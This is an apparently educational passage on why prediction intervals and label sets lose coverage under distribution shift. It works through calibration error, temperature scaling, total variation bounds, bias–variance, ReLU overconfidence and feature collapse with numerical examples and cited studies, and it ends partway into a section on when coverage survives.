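# Prediction intervals under distribution shift: why coverage falls and which methods keep most of it

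## Prediction intervals, coverage and kinds of distribution shift

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain an unknown quantity at a stated rate, called the nominal level, such as 95 times in 100. When the unknown is a category, the equivalent is a list of labels, usually called a prediction set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. At a nominal level of 95%, such statements should be true for 95% of patients.

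Neural networks can produce such intervals and sets. Training fits the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, to a collection of examples, and the nominal level is meant to hold for new cases that resemble those examples. In use, the new cases often differ, as when a disease becomes more common in winter or fog obscures a car camera's view. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data.

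This affects safety because a common safeguard is to hand a case to a person or another instrument when the model's uncertainty is high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, say that human doctors should take over when a diagnostic network has low confidence, and that a self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when the camera network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear. If confidence stays high on inputs the network gets wrong, nothing triggers the handover. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, argue that uncertainty estimates with this fault may be worse than none because they give users a false sense of security.

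### How to build an interval or a label set

Regression is the prediction of a number. One common approach trains a network to output two quantities for each input $x$, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and treats the answer as normally distributed around the mean. The 95% interval is then

$$[\mu(x) - 1.96\,\sigma(x),\ \mu(x) + 1.96\,\sigma(x)].$$

If the network predicts a fall in blood pressure of 12 mmHg with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, the interval runs from about 8.1 to 15.9 mmHg. Quantile regression instead trains the network to output the two ends of the interval directly, without assuming a normal distribution, so the interval need not be symmetric.

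For classification, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) uses the smallest set of labels whose predicted probabilities add up to at least 95%. One builds this set by adding labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 0.95. Suppose an image classifier gives cat 0.62, dog 0.25, deer 0.09, frog 0.04 and almost zero to the other six labels. Cat and dog total only 0.87, but adding deer brings the total to 0.96, so the set is {cat, dog, deer}. If the classifier had given cat 0.97, the set would contain only cat.

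Both recipes assume that the model's own probabilities are correct. If $\sigma(x)$ is too small, or the 0.97 is too high, the result is still labeled "95%" but contains the true outcome less than 95% of the time.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is the fraction of test cases whose true answer lies in the interval or set. For $N$ cases with inputs $x_i$, answers $y_i$ and intervals $C(x_i)$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y_i \in C(x_i)\},$$

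where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If 930 of 1,000 patients end up inside their 95% intervals, coverage is 93%, and the intervals under-cover by two points. Some of any such gap may be luck. With 1,000 cases and a true rate of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so a shortfall of two points is hard to put down to chance, while a shortfall of half a point means little.

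Width is the length of an interval, or the number of labels in a set. Kompa and colleagues express the length of a regression interval in standard deviations of the training answers, which makes widths comparable across tasks.

Coverage and width should be judged together, because high coverage or small width is easy to achieve alone. In a ten-class problem, the set of all ten labels always contains the right one. Even coverage that exactly matches the nominal level does not prove much. For example, a rule that ignores the input and returns the entire number line with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise has exactly 95% coverage. A classifier that names a single label for every image has small width even if it is often wrong. Between two methods with equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better. Under shift, intervals should ideally widen enough for coverage to hold.

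### Coverage on average and coverage for a given input

The definition above averages over a whole dataset, which makes it marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger demand that the interval contain the answer with probability 95% for each particular input:

$$P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for (almost) every } x.$$

Coverage within a group can be far lower than marginal coverage. Suppose that people under 25 make up 5% of a clinic's patients. If the prediction intervals contain the true value for every older patient but for none of the patients under 25, marginal coverage is exactly 95%, while coverage for the younger group is zero. Barber and colleagues give a similar example.

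No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data and still give useful intervals. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman that any method with this guarantee has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, leaving aside inputs that have positive probability. This is because, without some assumption of smoothness, the relation between input and answer could jump at exactly the input in question, and a finite sample might not show the jump. For example, a rule that returns the entire number line 95% of the time achieves 95% conditional coverage, but its intervals have infinite expected length.

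A weaker goal is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least, say, a tenth of the population. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage achieve this, because they miss at most 0.5% of all cases, and even if every miss fell within one such group, that group would still have 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method can achieve the goal with essentially shorter expected length than this kind of approach. Guarantees are still possible for narrower, pre-specified groups or under assumptions about smoothness. Most published measurements are of marginal coverage, which can be good even when coverage within a particular group is poor.

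### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label, and in the definition of Guo and colleagues a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. For regression, Gustafsson and colleagues use the same word for intervals whose coverage equals the nominal level.

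The expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the definition into a single number. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 60% of those are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

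The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. For $K$ classes, with probability $p_k$ on class $k$ and true label $y$, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, write it as

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k - \mathbb{1}\{k = y\}\bigr)^2,$$

averaged over the test cases. Lower is better. The average splits into three parts, uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is the spread of the labels themselves, resolution is the degree to which individual predictions depart from the overall label frequencies, and reliability is the miscalibration.

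The split matters because ECE has no term for resolution. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common labels a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has an ECE of zero, because its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right a tenth of the time. Its 95% sets contain all ten labels and have 100% coverage. Only the width of ten and the Brier score of 0.09, where a perfect prediction scores 0, show that it is useless. The cat-and-dog prediction above has a Brier score of about 0.022 if the animal is a cat and 0.096 if it is a dog, which is slightly worse than the useless classifier's 0.09.

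Coverage and calibration are usually correlated. Kompa and colleagues ranked methods on corrupted images and found nearly the same order by coverage as by expected calibration error (ECE). But ECE depends only on the top label, while coverage also depends on lower-ranked labels. For example, a classifier could assign probability 0.70 to cat and 0.26 to dog for every image in a set where 70% are cats and the rest are frogs. Its ECE would be zero, but its 95% prediction sets, {cat, dog}, would contain the true label only 70% of the time.

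### Temperature scaling

Much of the work on calibration uses one simple repair. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one constant $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

One chooses $T$ to make the correct labels in held-out labelled data as probable as possible. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T = 2$, the prediction of 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 becomes roughly 0.44, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.11, and the 95% set grows from three labels to four. The order of the labels does not change, so neither does accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property.

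Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 4.6% to 0.83% on a ten-class image task, and from 16.5% to 1.3% on a hundred-class task. They assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under a shift. Even without a shift, better calibration does not always improve decisions about when to hand a case over. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on a hundred-class task but did not improve the choice of which cases to decline, because that choice depends on how well the model ranks its predictions from safest to riskiest.

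### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the answers are noisy or because the model is wrong. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard names for these, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. For example, two patients with identical records may respond differently to the same drug, or a photograph may be too coarse to show which animal is in it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it.

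Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the second kind with a model trained on points of a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's predictions are wrong and its estimated standard deviation grows, as it should.

A reliable prediction interval has to allow for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gustafsson and colleagues note that the $\sigma(x)$ of a single network, like the one in the blood pressure example, represents only the aleatoric part. An interval built from it leaves out the possibility that the network is wrong.

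### Kinds of shift

A shift's effect on an interval depends on what changes and what stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) briefly defines the first three kinds of shift in the table. The fourth falls outside those definitions because the list of possible answers changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | The distribution of answers for a given input | Photographs become blurred, with the same animals in them |
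| Label shift | The frequency of each answer | The distribution of inputs for a given answer | Pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | The relation of answer to input | The distribution of inputs | A medical body lowers the threshold for high blood pressure |
| New classes | The list of possible answers | Nothing in particular | A network trained on cats and dogs receives a bird |

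Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and still in use in January, when it flags 5% of patients. Suppose that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of the others do. If the prevalence is 0.1%, a patient with a cough has about a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia. If it is 5%, the chance is 32%. The disease causes coughing as often as before, but the probability of pneumonia given a cough has risen more than thirtyfold. A correction that assumed covariate shift would hold that probability fixed and therefore greatly underestimate it.

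Lipton and colleagues stress that a model cannot be corrected for a shift without either labels from the new data or an assumption about what stays fixed. Without labels, the correction therefore depends heavily on which assumption is chosen. Roughly, covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the answer, and label shift suits those in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

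Papers use these terms differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies "label shift" to the arrival of new classes. Lipton and colleagues exclude that case by requiring that every class in the test data also occur in training. "Semantic shift" is a less ambiguous name for the arrival of new classes. Real shifts also combine different kinds. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate, and an image can show both at once. "Out-of-distribution", or OOD, describes any input from a distribution other than the training one, though many authors reserve it for extreme cases.

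### Three image datasets

Much of the evidence on classification comes from a few collections of very small images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, including 10,000 test images, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-10-C consists of those test images corrupted by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions, each at five intensities (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from Google Street View, also at 32 by 32 pixels, with 26,032 test images in the version described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*.

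The five intensities of CIFAR-10-C are comparable only within each type of corruption. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does at the same intensity. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), which adds its own corruptions, also cautions that equal severity does not mean equal difficulty. An average over all types at intensity three therefore mixes mild and severe damage.

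Ovadia and colleagues treat the corrupted images as covariate shift, since blurring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, and a prediction set can still contain that label. They use SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as entirely foreign inputs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. None of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is correct for a house number, so no prediction set can contain the right answer.

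## Why intervals fitted on one distribution miss on another

The width of a prediction interval comes from a model's errors on past data. If errors on new data are larger, intervals of the same width contain fewer of the true values. A shift can enlarge the errors in several ways, and most common uncertainty estimates don't grow with them.

### Width as a quantile of past errors

One simple way to build prediction intervals is to apply a trained model $\mu$ to 999 held-out cases and sort the absolute errors $|y - \mu(x)|$ from smallest to largest. The 950th error, $\tau$, is the half-width of the interval for every new case. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is at most $\tau$ with probability 950/1,000, or 95%.

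Other recipes have the same structure. A network that outputs a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ learns it by matching past squared errors, and its 95% interval contains the answer whenever $|y - \mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$ is at most 1.96. A 95% label set contains the true label whenever the labels ranked above it have a total probability below 0.95. Each recipe has a score for how badly the prediction fits the answer, and a threshold $\tau$ for that score. Coverage on new data is the fraction of new scores that stay within the threshold:

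$$\text{coverage on } Q = F_Q(\tau),$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the new data and $F_Q(\tau)$ is the probability that a score from $Q$ is at most $\tau$. Both Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) start from this expression. The threshold comes from the old distribution and the scores come from the new one. Covariate shift, label shift and their combinations all affect coverage through the distribution of scores, as Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out.

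Suppose errors on past data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.96. A clinic then switches to a noisier blood pressure cuff, and the standard deviation of the errors doubles. The new errors stay within 1.96 only about 67% of the time. If the new cuff is instead as precise as the old one but reads two units too high, coverage drops to about 48%. A cuff that halves the standard deviation raises coverage to 99.99%.

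A shift can raise or lower coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives the example of noise that changes over time. Intervals under-cover if the noise grows and may over-cover if it shrinks. Without further assumptions, we can't tell in advance which will happen.

### The total variation bound

We can bound the loss of coverage without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Let $A$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ for which $y$ lies in the interval $C(x)$. For a fixed model and threshold, $A$ is the same before and after the shift. Coverage is $P(A)$ on the old distribution $P$ and $Q(A)$ on the new distribution $Q$.

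The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any single event:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

Since $A$ is one of the events $B$,

$$|Q(A) - P(A)| \le d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

An interval with 95% coverage on $P$ has coverage of at least $0.95 - d_{TV}(P, Q)$ on $Q$, where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. The threshold depends on a random held-out sample, but the bound still holds for coverage averaged over such samples.

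The table compares this guarantee with the true coverage for normal errors. The interval is always ±1.96, and the old errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| New errors | Total variation distance | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.19 | 76% | 81% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.32 | 63% | 67% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.38 | 57% | 83% |
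| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.68 | 27% | 48% |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 0.99 | None | 0.1% |

The total variation bound is close to the truth when the spread grows, but loose when the mean moves. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) reports simulations with normal distributions that differ in mean or spread, and concludes that the bound is "too weak in general".

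When two distributions barely overlap, the total variation distance is close to 1 and the guarantee disappears, so coverage could be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose a model has correctly learned a straight-line relation from inputs between 0 and 1, and the new inputs lie between 2 and 3. The two ranges don't overlap, so the distance is 1. If the true relation continues along the same line and the errors keep the same distribution, coverage stays at 95%. If the relation bends at 1, the distance is still 1, but coverage may be zero.

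Measuring the distance between errors instead of between raw data removes some of this slack. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves such a bound for intervals built from held-out errors. The bound uses the total variation distance between the list of errors and the same list after the test case swaps places with an earlier case, averaged over all such swaps. This distance is never larger than the distance between the underlying data, and it can be much smaller. In the straight-line example it is 0, which gives the correct answer. In the table's fourth row, switching from signed to absolute errors reduces the distance from 0.68 to 0.57 and raises the guarantee from 27% to 38%.

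Coverage is a cumulative probability, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, can replace the total variation distance in the bound. It is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) bases its coverage bounds on a version of it. For example, suppose the new errors have the same continuous distribution as the old ones, except that an instrument rounds them to two decimal places. The total variation distance is then 1, because exact two-decimal values have probability zero under a continuous distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the absolute errors is only about 0.004, so coverage can change by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

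Even this distance ignores where the two distributions differ, a fault that Xu and colleagues find in total variation. If every error smaller than 1 became exactly 0, both distances would be about 0.68, but the fraction of errors within 1.96 would not change. Both distances are also hard to use in practice. Correia and Louizos note that one cannot realistically estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two densities. Measuring the new errors directly requires labelled examples from the new distribution, and with enough of those, one could instead count how often the intervals contain the answer. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction "debatable", because the guarantee approaches the nominal level only if the distance between the distributions approaches zero.

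Some methods assume instead that the shift is limited, for instance that no case becomes more than a certain number of times as frequent as before. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that this assumption, like the related one of a bounded f-divergence, excludes test data that could never have occurred in training. Corrections that reweight held-out errors have the same limitation, because they can't reweight a kind of case that is missing from the held-out data.

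### Noise, bias and variance

These bounds take the change in errors as given. To see why errors grow, and why a model's own estimate of its uncertainty may not grow with them, it helps to split the expected squared error into parts. Let $f(x)$ be the true average answer at input $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of the answers around it, and $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of a fitted model. Then

$$E\bigl[(y - \hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\bigl(f(x) - E[\hat f(x)]\bigr)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat f(x)\bigr)}_{\text{variance}},$$

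where the averages run over the new answer and over all the training sets one might have drawn. To derive this, write the error as

$$y - \hat f = (y - f) + (f - E[\hat f]) + (E[\hat f] - \hat f)$$

and square it. The cross products average to zero, because the noise in a new answer is independent of the training data and the first and last brackets both have mean zero.

Noise is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and bias and variance make up the epistemic part. Variance is easier to observe than bias. One can estimate it by refitting the model, either on bootstrap samples or from new random starts, and measuring how much the predictions differ. Bias is the distance between the average fitted model and the truth. Refitting shows what the average model predicts, but the truth at a new input is unknown.

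### A straight line fitted to a curve

For example, suppose $y$ equals $x^2$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. An analyst draws 100 points with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits a straight line by least squares. On average, the fitted line is $y = x - 1/6$.

Within the training range, this is a tolerable model. The line is too low by 0.17 at both ends and too high by 0.08 in the middle. The standard deviation of its residuals is about 0.125. That is more than the noise of 0.1, because the residuals also contain the average squared bias: $0.01 + 0.0056 = 0.0156 = 0.125^2$. The textbook 95% interval is

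$$\hat y(x) \pm t\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}},$$

where $s$ is the residual standard deviation, $n$ the number of points, $\bar x$ the average input and $t \approx 1.98$. Its half-width in the middle of the range is 0.25. Its marginal coverage between 0 and 1 is close to 95%, although coverage at the two ends is only about 80%.

Now the inputs shift to $x = 2$, a pure covariate shift. The line predicts 1.83 and the truth is 4, an error of 2.17. The square root in the formula has grown to 1.13, so the half-width is 0.28 and the interval runs from about 1.55 to 2.11. It would have to be more than eight times as wide to contain 95% of the answers. The formula widens the interval away from the data only to allow for uncertainty about which straight line is right.

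Bootstrap refits don't reveal the error either. At $x = 2$, the predictions of lines fitted to resampled data have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and nearly all fall between 1.6 and 2.1. The expected squared error there is the sum of 0.01 from noise, 0.005 from variance and 4.69 from squared bias. Refitting measures only the variance, which is about 0.1% of the total. An ensemble of lines trained from different random starts would do worse, because least squares has a single best line and all the members would converge to it.

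More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 10,000 points between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the bootstrap lines at $x = 2$ falls to 0.007, while the bias remains 2.17.

Here the analyst could have noticed the curvature in the residuals and fitted a quadratic, which would predict well at $x = 2$. But the same data are equally compatible with a function that follows $x^2$ up to 1 and is flat afterwards, and for that function the quadratic would be badly wrong at $x = 2$. Data between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish the two functions, so any interval at $x = 2$ depends on an assumption about how the relation continues beyond 1.

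### What standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty omit

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that bias remains important in neural networks because of how they learn, even though they are much more flexible than straight lines. Training on a limited sample requires some form of regularization, such as stopping early or penalizing large weights. This makes the fitted function smoother and reduces its variance, but also pulls it systematically away from the truth, so a network may not learn the true function even if it can represent it.

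Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Approximation error arises if no setting of the weights gives the true function. Estimation bias is the systematic pull just described. Data uncertainty is the variation between models trained on different samples, and procedural uncertainty is the variation between models trained on the same sample from different random starts. Distributional uncertainty comes from a shift between the training and test data. Standard methods measure only variation between models, which leaves out approximation error and estimation bias. A deep ensemble also misses data uncertainty because all its members are trained on the same data, so even with infinitely many members, their disagreement would reflect only procedural uncertainty.

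To measure the omissions, Jiménez and colleagues simulated data from a function that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the noise is almost zero, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is large. Because they knew the true function, they could draw 20 fresh training sets, train ten networks on each, and measure the full variance and the bias. With 100 training points, the full variance averaged 0.041 (a standard deviation of about 0.20). The variance estimate from a deep ensemble of ten networks was only 0.007 (a standard deviation of about 0.08), and the ensemble's average bias was 0.15. With 500 points, the ensemble's standard deviation was about 0.06 and its bias 0.10. Training on bootstrap samples gave similar figures.

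The missing bias reappeared under another name. The usual training objective for $\sigma(x)$ pushes it to match the squared error of the prediction, whatever the cause of that error. According to a derivation that Jiménez and colleagues take from earlier work, its expected square is

$$E[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \bigl(f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2 + \sigma^2(x).$$

On the left of the simulated data, where the ensemble had not learned the oscillations, it estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty, although the noise was actually low and the epistemic uncertainty high. The straight line's residuals also mixed model error with noise, which raised the noise estimate from the true 0.1 to 0.125.

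This mislabelling does little harm to coverage within the training distribution, because the interval is wide enough whichever part of the uncertainty the width is attributed to. It matters under a shift, because $\sigma(x)$ was fitted to include the bias at the old inputs but not at the new ones. The simulation involves no shift, so it demonstrates the omission but not the resulting loss of coverage.

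Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also be too large. In the same simulation, the approximate Bayesian methods Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2 with 100 training points, far above the measured 0.041. Jiménez and colleagues attribute high Bayesian estimates on small samples to a failure to learn the function. They found that estimates across methods were largely uncorrelated with the bias. They recommend treating an estimate as a lower bound on the model's true epistemic uncertainty and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

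Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favourable to ensembles. They split a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty into the parts due to resampling the data and to random starts, and found across several classification tasks that random starts account for most of it. An ensemble therefore misses relatively little of the variance. This is compatible with the argument about bias, because their theory assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution, which makes approximation error zero by definition. The assumption is false for the straight line, and may be false for real models too.

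### Why ReLU networks can grow more confident far from the data

Many neural networks are similar to the line example because they are built from linear pieces. They use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$, and their other operations are sums and multiplications by constants. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

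Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies for a classifier. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and return to it later. As there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the raw score of each label $k$ is

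$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ no longer change. Unless two labels tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the gap between the top score and every other score grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax function turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so the top label's probability tends to 1.

With two labels, a gap of 1 between the scores gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The 95% prediction set should grow as the input becomes stranger, but it shrinks to a single label once confidence exceeds 95%.

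Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every direction, as long as no two labels share the same vector $v_k$ in any region, which they consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling does not prevent it. Dividing the scores by 2 halves the gap, so the input must move roughly twice as far to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 1. ReLU regression networks have a similar property, since far from the data their predicted mean follows a straight line in every direction, whatever the true function does.

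Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

The theorem concerns a limit that real images cannot approach, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so no image lies infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. When they forced the enlarged noise back into the permitted range, more than 98% of the results still received a confidence above 95%, but they had constructed these inputs to be misleading. On ordinary photographs from four other collections, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was between 0.74 and 0.80, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. The network had no correct label for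 these photographs, so its confidence should have fallen much further.

The effect also depends on the design of the network. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, approaches equal probabilities for all labels far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a particular kind of extra class to a ReLU network prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original labels. Training can also help, but unevenly. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to fool it, its average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs from a hundred other classes, was still 0.76.

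### How unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

Extreme distance is one route to false confidence. Another, usually called feature collapse, needs no distance at all. A classifier computes a list of internal quantities, or features, from an input, and its last layer turns those features into scores. Write the features as $h(x)$. If a new input $x'$ has the same features as a training image $x$, then

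$$h(x') = h(x) \;\Rightarrow\; p(x') = p(x) \;\Rightarrow\; C(x') = C(x).$$

The new input receives the same probabilities and the same prediction set as the old one, however different the two are.

Training a classifier to separate its labeled classes encourages it to discard other differences, because preserving them doesn't lower the loss. Suppose that all the trucks in a training set have large flat sides and none of the animals do. A network may then learn a feature for large flat sides and ignore whether there are wheels. A photograph of a garden shed would activate this feature fully, and the network would label it a truck with the confidence it learned from real trucks, because its features omit the information in the pixels that distinguishes a shed from a truck.

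No method that works only with the features or the output can undo this. Temperature scaling, a more elaborate last layer and a confidence threshold would all treat the shed and the truck the same way. Distances between features have the same weakness. Jiménez and colleagues describe several methods that use such distances as a proxy for uncertainty, and cite the criticism that being far away in feature space is not the same as being out-of-distribution. The outcome depends on which features the network has kept. If it also has a feature for wheels, the shed may land between the classes and receive a low confidence.

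The opposite problem occurs when a new input varies in a way that the training inputs did not. The training data then don't constrain the corresponding weights, which is a particular difficulty for Bayesian neural networks.

### Why one temperature cannot follow falling accuracy

Most shifts are less drastic than a shed appearing among images of trucks. The images become somewhat blurred or rotated, and accuracy declines gradually. Temperature scaling generally doesn't correct for these shifts, because the temperature that was right before the shift is wrong afterwards.

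For example, a classifier with two labels might give them scores that differ by 6 on every clear image and by 4 on every blurred one, and be right on 95% of the clear images and 70% of the blurred ones. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.04 makes its confidence 95% on clear images but 88% on blurred ones, which is 18 points too high. A temperature of 4.72 would correct the confidence on blurred images but lower it to 78% on clear ones. The scores are closer together on blurred images, but not by enough to match the fall in accuracy, and dividing all scores by the same constant cannot correct that.

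Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, observed this pattern in image classifiers of the time. They fitted temperature scaling and several more flexible corrections on ordinary held-out images from CIFAR-10, then distorted the test images in steps until accuracy was close to chance. As they sheared the images more strongly, the networks spread their probabilities over more labels, as they should, but expected calibration error still rose whichever correction was used.

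Fitting a temperature on undistorted images still usually helped. Averaged over all distortions, it reduced the calibration error of all four CIFAR-10 networks, from 0.32 to 0.16 in one case but only from 0.159 to 0.150 in another. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it helped five of the seven networks and made the other two worse.

Tomani and colleagues then fitted the temperature on held-out images with added random noise of varying strength. The error fell further for nine of the eleven networks, and the error of 0.16 fell to 0.05. This is consistent with the argument above, because a temperature fitted to a mixture of clean and distorted images is a compromise between the values each would need. It works to the extent that the real shift resembles the artificial one.

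### When a set holds one label, coverage equals accuracy

Miscalibrated confidence turns into lost coverage through the size of the prediction sets. Since a set always contains the top label, the true label can be in it in two ways: either it is the top label, or it is one of the others that the set includes. This gives

$$\text{coverage} = \text{accuracy} + P(\text{top label wrong, true label elsewhere in the set}).$$

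When every set holds one label, the last term is zero and coverage equals accuracy. Coverage is then the same whether the nominal level is 95%, 90% or 80%.

Many classifiers come close to this condition. Kompa and colleagues found that an ordinary network's prediction sets contained an average of 1.03 labels for MNIST test images and 1.26 for CIFAR-10 test images, with coverage of 99.7% and 96.9%. They comment that high coverage without a shift mainly reflects high accuracy. Such coverage is weak evidence that the network can estimate its own uncertainty, since an accurate network without this ability would achieve almost the same figures.

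If blur reduces accuracy to 60% and each set still holds one label, coverage is also 60%. To restore 95% coverage, the sets would have to include the true label in 35 of every 40 cases where the top label is wrong. The network would have to add labels for the right images and rank the true label high enough to be among them. The experiments on sheared images suggest that networks do add labels under a shift, but measured coverage losses show that they often add too few.

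### When coverage survives a shift

None of these mechanisms necessarily reduces coverage. Coverage, $F_Q(\tau)$, depends only on how the new scores compare with the threshold, and they can remain below it in several ways.

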